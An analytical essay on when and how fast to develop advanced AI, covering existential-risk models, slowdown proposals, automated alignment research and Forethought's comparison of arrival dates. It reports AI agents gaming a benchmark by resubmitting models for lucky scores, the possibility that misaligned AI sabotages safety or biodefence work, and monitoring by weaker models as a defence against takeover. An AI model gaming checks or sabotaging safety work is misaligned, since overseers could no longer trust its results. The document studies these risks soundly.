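Doubling research lowers existential risk in this example only if losing safety's five-year lead adds less than about 1.9 points to the risk from AI. The doubling should therefore be welcome to someone who expects AI to be fairly safe even without the missing research, but not to someone who thinks AI would probably be catastrophic without it.

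### Risk per year and risk per transition

The war in this example is a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. The arrival of AI is a step risk, or transition risk, which comes from a particular event, however long the wait. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are usually treated as state risks, and the first superintelligence as a step risk.

Suppose that a period of technological development takes 50 years and carries a 9.5% risk of catastrophe. The world then doubles its pace and gets through the same development in 25 years. What happens to the risk depends on where it comes from:

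| Source of the risk | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time: 0.2% a year at any pace | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Steps: ten dangerous inventions, equally risky at any pace | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Haste: yearly risk quadruples when the pace doubles | 9.5% | 18% |

A participant in a forum discussion of economic growth compared the effect of faster or slower progress on risk to running or walking through rain. A runner gets less wet than a walker by spending less time in the rain, but if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, both would hit the same number.

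The advent of AI looks like a step risk, incurred once rather than every year, but it may shrink if researchers use the time before it well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares this benefit of waiting with the state risk, which builds up from other sources each year. The paper's rough guess is that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on AI's goals would cut this by about one percentage point. For the other sources, it uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk per century, which are about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, about the same for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. On these figures, a year's delay would add only about 0.002 percentage points of state risk and remove a whole point of AI risk.

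On these figures, delay would lower total risk even if the guess about AI research were a hundred times too high. The doubling example assumes a yearly risk of 0.2%, which is about a hundred times Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change combined, so the 1.9 points saved would be almost nothing on his estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a better reason to hurry. New technologies such as synthetic biology could bring dangerous steps of their own, and a safe superintelligence might help people survive them. The argument for speed therefore relies mostly on dangers that hardly exist yet, which are the hardest to estimate.

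Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a model by Binder in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional yearly improvement in its safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. This rule maximizes the chance that humanity reaches the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, waiting another year lowers the first chance by 0.2%. If research during that year raises the second chance from 50% to 51%, a 2% increase, waiting is better. Launching becomes better once another year of research would raise the chance of success by less than 0.2% of its current value.

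### Growth that pays for safety

Economists have argued that growth can lower existential risk because people spend more on safety as they get richer. The best-known version is *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2020 and later revised with Philip Trammell. The original describes a "time of perils" in which people can build technologies that could destroy humanity but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth raises the risk at first but ends this period sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the reasoning: if we would spend much more on safety once we were richer, and every year carries some risk, we should want to become richer quickly.

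The shift towards safety happens because extra consumption matters less to someone who already has a lot, while survival matters as much as ever. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, a pattern Aschenbrenner and Trammell call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) conclude that acceleration typically lowers the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe, and add that faster growth means less time at each level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) restate the conclusion in terms of the growth rate with the lowest total risk, which they find is typically above zero and could easily be high.

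According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the later model makes the risk at any moment

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

where m̃ is a constant, C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume, and the rest of output, 1 − x, goes to reducing existential risk. The exponents ε and β set how strongly consumption and safety spending affect the risk. Suppose, to pick simple numbers, that ε is 1 and β is 2. If consumption doubles, the risk doubles unless people also devote a larger share of output to safety. To keep the risk where it was, they would have to raise that share from 5% to 33%. If safety spending works much better and β is 10, raising it to 11% is enough. Any larger increase lowers the risk. So the benefits of growth depend on how well safety spending works and on whether anyone actually does the spending.

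The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that they will. He argues that governments may build dangerous weapons and technologies for fear that a rival will conquer or outcompete them, and that this fear doesn't go away when people get rich. Participants discuss his criticism in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly allow for this, since they accept that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough.

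The model is also difficult to apply to AI because its main result concerns acceleration that is neutral between sectors, whereas an intelligence explosion would speed up AI research before it sped up laws, treaties or most other protections. The pace itself might also be dangerous. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bringing risky experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged, but that faster growth raises it if danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (the "haste" row of the table). They still find that some growth is better than none as long as there is any state risk.

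That result counts against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that the world should grow faster than it does now. If the safest growth rate were 2% a year and the world were growing at 3%, slowing down would lower the risk. The newsletter *AI acceleration* argues for speeding up AI by quoting the paper's claim that the trade-off between growth and safety is "typically illusory". But that claim covers technology in general, and AI could be an exception for the reasons given in the paper.

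A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument for faster growth might fail if risk reaches a very high peak before it falls, as it might with advanced AI. Suppose the peak carries a 50% risk however quickly the world passes it. Reaching it sooner then avoids only the small state risk of the years before it, and gives researchers less time to try to lower the peak. The commenter also noted that most people worried about existential risk want a larger share of resources to go to safety at the same rate of growth, rather than slower growth. This could lower the peak without delaying the benefits.

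### Slowing AI on purpose

The dispute in 2026 is mainly about the pace of AI, not of the whole economy. Slowing AI is easier to justify, because a policy can hold back capability research while safety research continues or even speeds up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for slowing capability gains in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), he thinks this could give researchers another year or two to work on AI's goals, on understanding how models work inside, and on testing. He also thinks today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, so each extra month is more useful.

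Other people want a longer slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce a podcast interview about "Plan A", in which the United States and China would agree to slow AI development, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and change would feel faster than in any earlier period of history, so "slow" in this debate means slow compared with an intelligence explosion.

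The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed four ways to slow down a leading AI company. The company could pause improvements and use all its computing power to serve customers. It could reserve fixed shares of its computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could do its AI research with models that are nine months old. Or outside assessors could cap the existential risk the company may cause, for example at 1% a month.

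These methods differ in how the extra time is used. As Gan explains, a slowdown spreads the same capability gains over more months, so it adds state risk from models already in use and, if nothing else changes, leaves the step risk of building stronger models unchanged. A pause that gives all computing power to customers is a poor way to improve safety, because the danger from existing models continues and the company puts no computing power into safety research. A pause that instead moves computing power to safety research can lower the risk of every later model.

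Gan works through an example based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. A rival would need about a year to catch up with the leader, so the leader can take up to 30 months without being overtaken. Safety research must have cut the monthly danger by a factor of 57 by the end, which is nearly six halvings. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months.

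The company also has to develop the AI within those 30 months. Gan's solution is to do only safety research at first and then follow the full-speed development path, starting later. Because computing power quadruples every year in the example, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to do what would have taken half of it a year earlier, and it can use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

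If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, no plan can meet both the risk cap and the deadline, because even 30 months of safety research alone would not be enough. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity. The 75% risk is also a judgement, and someone who puts it much lower has less to gain from waiting.

Gan's model also leaves out how a rival would behave. If one company slows down and a less careful one takes the lead, the slowdown could raise total risk even if it made the first company's models safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between companies and finds that giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but lowers the risk of catastrophe on one side of a cutoff and raises it on the other. So even in a fairly simple model, knowing that a policy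 speeds up AI is not enough to tell whether it makes AI more dangerous.

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a different reason to keep delays short. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it succeeds. Launching it immediately would therefore increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Safety research should progress fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

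Bostrom's argument counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it doesn't show that speed lowers existential risk. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe and another year of research would cut this to 19%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 81%, a relative gain of 1.25%. People with 40 years left face a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, so on Bostrom's measure they should launch now, at least in the simple version of his model. But ordinary deaths don't count as existential catastrophes. If the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes is 0.2%, waiting a year gains about six times what it loses.

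The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström disagrees with Bostrom much more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he describes papers by Bostrom and Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered. The paper also cites Bostrom's earlier argument that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. Someone could therefore accept all his estimates about AI and still favour a much longer delay than is optimal in his models.

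## Is work done early worth more than work left until AI can help?

Slowing AI down gives people more time for protective work, but they still have to decide what to do first. Someone who wants to make AI safer could start research now, spend a few years recruiting researchers, or wait for AI systems that can do the same research in a week. If starting early makes some kinds of work more valuable and others less, people can rank interventions partly by timing, without forecasting the whole transition.

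### Ord's case for building first

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out the main considerations. One is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI wasn't the largest risk, that regulation mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Her choice wasn't foolish, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

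Other work also gains from an early start. If a community is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort the sooner it changes course. A skill learned early is useful for more years. Money can earn interest and recruits can find more recruits, so Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse. Research that has to be done in sequence may also need a head start. Ord is least sure of this, because the examples he knows from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

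He concludes that people should start by setting a course, training and recruiting, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Some early research is still worthwhile, for instance to find out whether a risk is real or to make the field respectable. But he finds it plausible that research on specific risks is less than a tenth as valuable now as it would be later, and that work on growth or direction is ten times as valuable now as later.

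These guesses assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which was reasonable given the expert surveys of the time. Both effects are smaller when the risk is closer. If effort spent on growth compounds at 15% a year, an hour becomes 66 hours after thirty years but only two after five. Nearsightedness also matters less, because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. With five years left, Ord's reasoning therefore favours much more direct research than it did in 2014. In the more recent *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their work around that uncertainty.

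### Hedging against an early deadline

Not knowing when AI will arrive is a reason to do some research early. If it arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra year of work matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that only people working today can help in that case, whereas many others will have the chance if AI arrives late.

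His model starts from problems whose difficulty is almost unknown. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 100 to 10 million researcher-years to solve, and each of the five tenfold ranges between those numbers is equally likely to contain the true figure. Increasing the total work from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much extra work. The chance of success therefore grows with the logarithm of total work, and the value of one extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to all the work that people will do before the deadline.

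Cotton-Barratt uses this rule to compare safety work that assumes AI will arrive within 20 years (S, for soon) with work that assumes it will take 20 to 70 years (L, for later):

value of S ÷ value of L = (pS ÷ pL) × (nS ÷ nL) × (rL ÷ rS)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how well targeted today's work on it would be, and r is the total work the problem will receive in time. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early arrival was about a fifth as likely as later arrival, but on these figures an extra year of work on it was worth about three times as much.

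That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date. Under this assumption, only the probabilities and the amounts of past work matter. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. He thinks the truth lies between the two models, and concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude.

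Even that modest conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. In the first model, using the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12 and using the highest gives 153, though perhaps no one person gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates. Cotton-Barratt himself warns that the result depends heavily on the logarithm.

### When AI can do the same work

With logarithmic returns, AI research could greatly reduce the value of an extra year of human work. Suppose people will put 1,000 researcher-years into the problem described above, and AI will add another 100,000 before the answer is needed. Without AI, one more human year would raise the chance of success by about 1 in 11,500. With AI, the total is 101,000 years and the same human year raises the chance by about 1 in 1.2 million, which is 99% less. If AI can't do this kind of work, the total stays at 1,000 and the human year keeps its full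 value.

Even if AI work is a poor substitute for human work, it takes away much of the value of starting early. If a year of AI work is worth a tenth of a human year, the early human year loses 91% of its value, and if it is worth a hundredth, the early year still loses half. But AI help may not come in time. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, an early year keeps about 21% of its value, which is twenty times more than if help were certain. This is Cotton-Barratt's hedging argument again, that early research is mostly useful in the scenarios where AI doesn't do it later.

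*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons against leaving almost everything except alignment to superintelligence. The argument for doing so is that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand helps only until then.

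Some dangers may arise before AI can help with them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to arise before the risk of AI takeover, since an AI-driven takeover is easier when powerful people assist it. If the group succeeded, nobody else could use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

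Opportunities can also disappear before AI can help. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials take years to learn a subject, and politicians and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years. AI might not shorten these periods much, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may largely be those who were in charge when it began.

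Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to superintelligence, and one has an 80% chance of winning everything. If each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, the underdog should prefer a guaranteed 20% (worth 0.45) to a 20% chance of everything (worth 0.20). The favourite should also prefer a guaranteed 80% (0.89) to its 80% chance of everything (0.80). But once the favourite has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and honouring the deal only 0.89. So the countries need to sign early and have some way to hold the winner to the deal, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very challenging.

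Finally, early work can change what help AI gives, when it arrives and who can use it. Collecting good data on a problem may let people train an AI to solve it months sooner. Governments can change the procurement rules that keep officials from using the best models. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters politicians or challenges them, and whether only a few companies or a wider public can consult it.

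Ord's point about nearsightedness still applies here. If a space treaty signed in 2027 lasts 60 years, any mistakes in it will last as long. The safest early agreements may be those that postpone a decision, such as the temporary ban MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System.

### A test for what to start now

Their reasons can be turned into three questions about any intervention:

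1. Will the problem become urgent before AI can help with it?
2. Will the chance to act disappear before then, or does the work involve delays that AI can't shorten?
3. Would the work make AI's help come sooner, improve it, or get it to more of the people who need it?

A yes to any of these questions is a reason to start the work now, but if every answer is no, people can leave it to AI and lose little.

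| Intervention | What happens if people wait | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for drugs by hand | AI does the search faster | Later, except for drugs people need soon |
| Safeguards against a small group seizing power | The group may act before help arrives, or block the safeguards | Now |
| A deal between rivals to share power | The winner no longer has a reason to sign | Now |
| Secure AI tools for officials | Officials lack good advice when they most need it | Now |
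| Defences against nanotechnology | Probably little, because the danger is likely to come late | Mostly later, with a few experts now |

This test sorts interventions by timing, but it doesn't show that they lower risk. Giving more people access to AI advice, for example, could also give more people access to weapons knowledge. Efforts to get AI's help sooner could also speed the arrival of dangerous AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that there is less room for sudden improvement when AI takes over the research. This might make the explosion gentler, but it would also make it start sooner.

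A more basic objection is that this reasoning assumes an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for one earlier in their paper, but anyone who rejects that argument has less reason to follow the test. If AI improves gradually, governments have more time to negotiate treaties and correct bad ones, so early action is less urgent. AI also contributes less research in the meantime. If it adds only 1,000 researcher-years to the human 1,000, an early human year loses half its value instead of 99%. Doubt about an explosion therefore strengthens the case for ordinary research relative to early institution-building.

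People disagree widely about this premise. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra published in 2026, the host, Rob Wiblin, says that thoughtful people's forecasts of AI's peak effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year.

### Can AI already do alignment research?

The case for leaving other problems to AI excludes alignment, but AI companies plan to hand much of that work to AI too. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that AI can already do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks.

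Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and submitted the result for scoring on three to five benchmarks. It then chose what to try next based on its scores and the other agents' results. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, to check that improvements weren't limited to the tests the agents had practised on.

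For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the check for lost abilities was loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The fixes may therefore have made the models worse at following instructions, though the samples were too small to rule out chance.

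Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test of whether the agents needed human direction, 30 runs started from human ideas and 30 started without them, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, whereas the people received $150.

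Chen and colleagues then had a slightly weaker AI, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution scored 65% in simulated conversations that tested for all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training before Sonnet began, but the result is relevant to any plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next.

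Where a failure already has good benchmarks, then, another year of human work on it may soon be close to the 99% case. Most of what humans still contributed was choosing and checking the benchmarks. An earlier Anthropic study of automated alignment research also concludes that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If one person's year of work on better evaluations made AI's 100,000 researcher-years 1% more productive, it would add the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years, a thousand times what that person could contribute directly. This is Ord's argument for growth, applied to AI systems instead of recruits.

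Many important questions have no benchmark, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation that nobody can stage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI research on such questions will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. These mistakes may also differ from human ones, and some of the arguments may be too hard for people to assess. Because AI systems share training data and often weights, they are also more likely to make the same mistake. Three reviewers who each miss a flaw 10% of the time will all miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they have identical blind spots.

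Even in the August experiment, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. They reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that an AI more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring. They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if AI did both kinds of research, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer.

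### Crunch time

Cotra uses "crunch time" for the period when AI is rapidly automating AI research but people can still control it. She thinks it could last only about a year. She proposes moving a large share of AI labour during that period from making AI more capable to protective work, such as alignment, defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, and better collective decisions. She would also like governments and companies to stretch the period to ten years or more, with the extra time spent mainly on protective work.

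The plan requires a window of at least six months or so that people can recognise as it approaches. It also requires AI that is good at more than AI research, because a system that could only make its successors learn faster would shorten the time available without helping people use it. Misaligned AI might sabotage the work. Cotra points out that the risk of sabotage extends beyond alignment research, since an AI that wanted to threaten people with a bioweapon later would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence now.

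If the plan makes sense, funders should prepare to spend differently. Cotra says over 80% of her organisation's grant money goes on salaries, and that within a few years most of it might go on computing power for AI researchers instead. But the leading company might keep its best model to itself, or computing power might become too expensive. A funder could partly protect itself by owning chips, which it could rent out until it needed them, or shares in companies whose value would rise with the price of chips. It would also have to decide quickly. Cotra describes a process in which a junior employee's proposal passes through up to four layers of approval, and doubts it would suit a billion-dollar grant.

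Cotra still wants people to concentrate now on whatever AI will be worst at speeding up. Her examples are stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, which take years to build, and public familiarity with ideas such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. Running more AI systems in parallel wouldn't speed up serial research much either.

Cotra thinks that if the companies' own version of the plan fails, the most likely reason is that they won't move enough AI labour to safety. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, no company has committed to moving a specific share. Cotra imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people that assigns only 100 of them to safety. If those 100 worked for a year on the problem in the substitution example, they would raise the total from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,100, and a year of early human work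 would lose only 9% of its value.

If the company assigned half its AI labour instead, the total would be 51,000 researcher-years and the chance of solving the problem would be 33 percentage points higher. Securing such a commitment in advance could therefore achieve far more than any single early research project. But the commitment would be hard to enforce. Cotra says that regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing, and she doubts that governments currently have people with enough technical knowledge to do this.

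## Which arrival dates for advanced AI give an action the most effect?

A company's promise to spend half its AI labour on safety helps only if somebody secures it before AI automates AI research. There is hardly time to negotiate if automation comes in 2027, and if it comes in 2045, the company that made the promise may no longer be in the lead. The value of many interventions depends on the arrival date in similar ways, so people who can't say when AI will arrive still have to decide which dates to prepare for. They need to know how likely each date is and how much leverage they would have if AI arrived then. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that likelihood has received far more attention than leverage.

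### Why early arrival might deserve the most effort

One reason to prepare for early arrival is that less safety work would have been done by then. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, an extra year of safety work is worth twice as much when the total is half as large. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If safety work grew at that rate, there would be two to six times as much of it by 2035 as by 2027, and an extra year of work would achieve between a half and a sixth as much.

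The same growth also helps people who wait. A funder whose money grew by 25% a year would have six times as much to spend in 2035, which would make up for each dollar achieving a sixth as much. Neglect is therefore a stronger reason to act early for a researcher than for a funder, because a researcher can't work six times as many hours. But a researcher at the start of a career may have far more influence by 2035.

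Early arrival is also easier to prepare for. *Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026) summarises AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that if AI arrives soon, we probably already know which companies and countries will build it, what techniques they will use and who will be in government. Someone preparing for 2045 has to guess all of this.

Most people in this debate also think early arrival is more dangerous, but it doesn't follow that effort achieves more there. Imagine a project that multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1:

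| Chance of survival without the project | With the project | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 |

The project helps most when the chance of survival is about 50%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late should therefore prepare for early arrival, while a pessimist who puts it at 5% and 50% should prepare for late arrival. TsviBT (2023) takes the pessimistic view in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks that if artificial general intelligence arrived within five years, nobody would have solved alignment and everyone would die, so more people should work on things that help in twenty or fifty years. Delaney lists arguments for preparing for early arrival and for late arrival, and finds those for early arrival a bit stronger. He suggests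 planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

The best arrival date to prepare for depends partly on how high the overall existential risk is. People who disagree about that risk will disagree about how much effect an action has at each date, even if they agree about everything else.

### Forethought's three dates

In a note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

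In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to develop advanced AI, and better software drives most of the intelligence explosion. Governments have barely begun to use AI, and no binding international agreements govern the technology. People working on safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend it well. By 2035, AI at today's level or better has had about a decade to spread through the economy. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken the current leaders, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

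Taylor and MacAskill expect a later explosion to be slower. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or building more of them. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and the faster ones will probably be automated first, so an early explosion would run on the fastest loop. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to find, AI arrives later and then improves more slowly. A slower explosion gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI workers that people can still control. It should also lower the risk of AI systems seizing control from people, because the best available defences use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones, and this works less well when capability jumps.

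Later arrival has drawbacks too. By 2035 governments and philanthropists may already have funded the best ways to prevent takeover, leaving fewer good opportunities for anyone else. Today's models may be unusually safe because they learn a lot about human values from human text. A later system trained from scratch to win strategy games might not learn about them. Taylor and MacAskill still think takeover risk quite likely falls the later advanced AI arrives.

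The comparison uses the earlier split between existential and trajectory impact, with AI takeover in place of existential catastrophe. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator or a war would probably have ruined the future anyway, so an argument based only on how much risk someone can remove is incomplete.

### Multiplying out the estimate

To compare the value of a future without takeover across the three dates, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all of it comes from futures close to the best possible. Such a future has to clear four hurdles:

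- Fewer than 20 people must not end up controlling nearly all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, may destroy civilisation or badly damage it over the next century or so.
- Enough people with power must have good-enough values, meaning values that would lead them to the best ones if they reflected well.
- They must actually reflect well, without locking in their views too soon, and must manage to trade with people who want something else.

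Each author estimated the chance of clearing each hurdle, given no takeover and success at the hurdles before it. The last two rows compare the products of their estimates with the totals in the note.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
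| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and trade | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |
| Total in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even the smallest numbers that round to her percentages give 0.152. MacAskill's estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.042, not 0.043. These corrections don't change the order of the dates, but on Taylor's estimates a future without takeover is worth 75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, rather than the note's 93%.

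Both authors put 2035 first, partly because the risk of an American coup falls over time while China's chance of a decisive advantage rises, and the middle date avoids the worst of both. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, with a 22% risk that a small group then seizes power. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with a 50% risk that extreme concentration of power follows. Together these come to a risk of about 24%, which leaves her 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. By 2045, the American coup risk has fallen to 7%, but China's chance of a decisive advantage has risen to 50%.

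MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's mainly because he sets a higher bar for good-enough values. He gives some weight to the view that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism would clear it. The higher bar doesn't matter much for comparing dates, since a bar that is equally high at every date cancels out.

The reported 2035 total is 1.29 times the 2027 total for Taylor (0.27 ÷ 0.21) and 1.54 times for MacAskill (0.068 ÷ 0.044). So if a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. These thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. If she thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, they double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

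### How easily the order changes

One defensible change to Taylor's estimates would put 2027 first. She gives good reflection and trade a 40% chance in 2045, partly because she worries that AI-generated ideologies will have corrupted people's values by then. If that danger came by 2035 and lowered her estimate for that year from 55% to 40%, the 2035 total would be 0.200, below the 0.210 for 2027.

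MacAskill's ranking of 2035 first is more robust. Changing only one of his 2035 estimates for values would put 2027 ahead only if that estimate fell from 19.5% to under 12.5%, which is less than he gives any date. But 2027 only narrowly ranks second. If the chance of good-enough values in 2027 were 15% instead of 16%, 2045 would overtake it.

Most of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the rows for values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. Together they put 2035 ahead by 25% on Taylor's estimates and 47% on MacAskill's. The row for extreme concentration of power puts it ahead by only 5% and 8%, although the note names this as the main thing that lowers the value of early futures. (Milder concentration of power, such as rule by a hundred people, is included in the row for values.) Taylor calls her numbers for both values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially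 unsure about reflection.

These two rows may not belong in a ranking by existential risk, since a future that merely falls short of the best isn't a catastrophe. Without them, 2035 leads 2027 by only 4% on Taylor's estimates and 6% on MacAskill's, so a researcher would prefer 2027 if they could remove slightly more takeover risk in 2027 than in 2035. The right threshold probably lies between these figures and the original 29% and 54%, because a civilisation run permanently on bad values might lose enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

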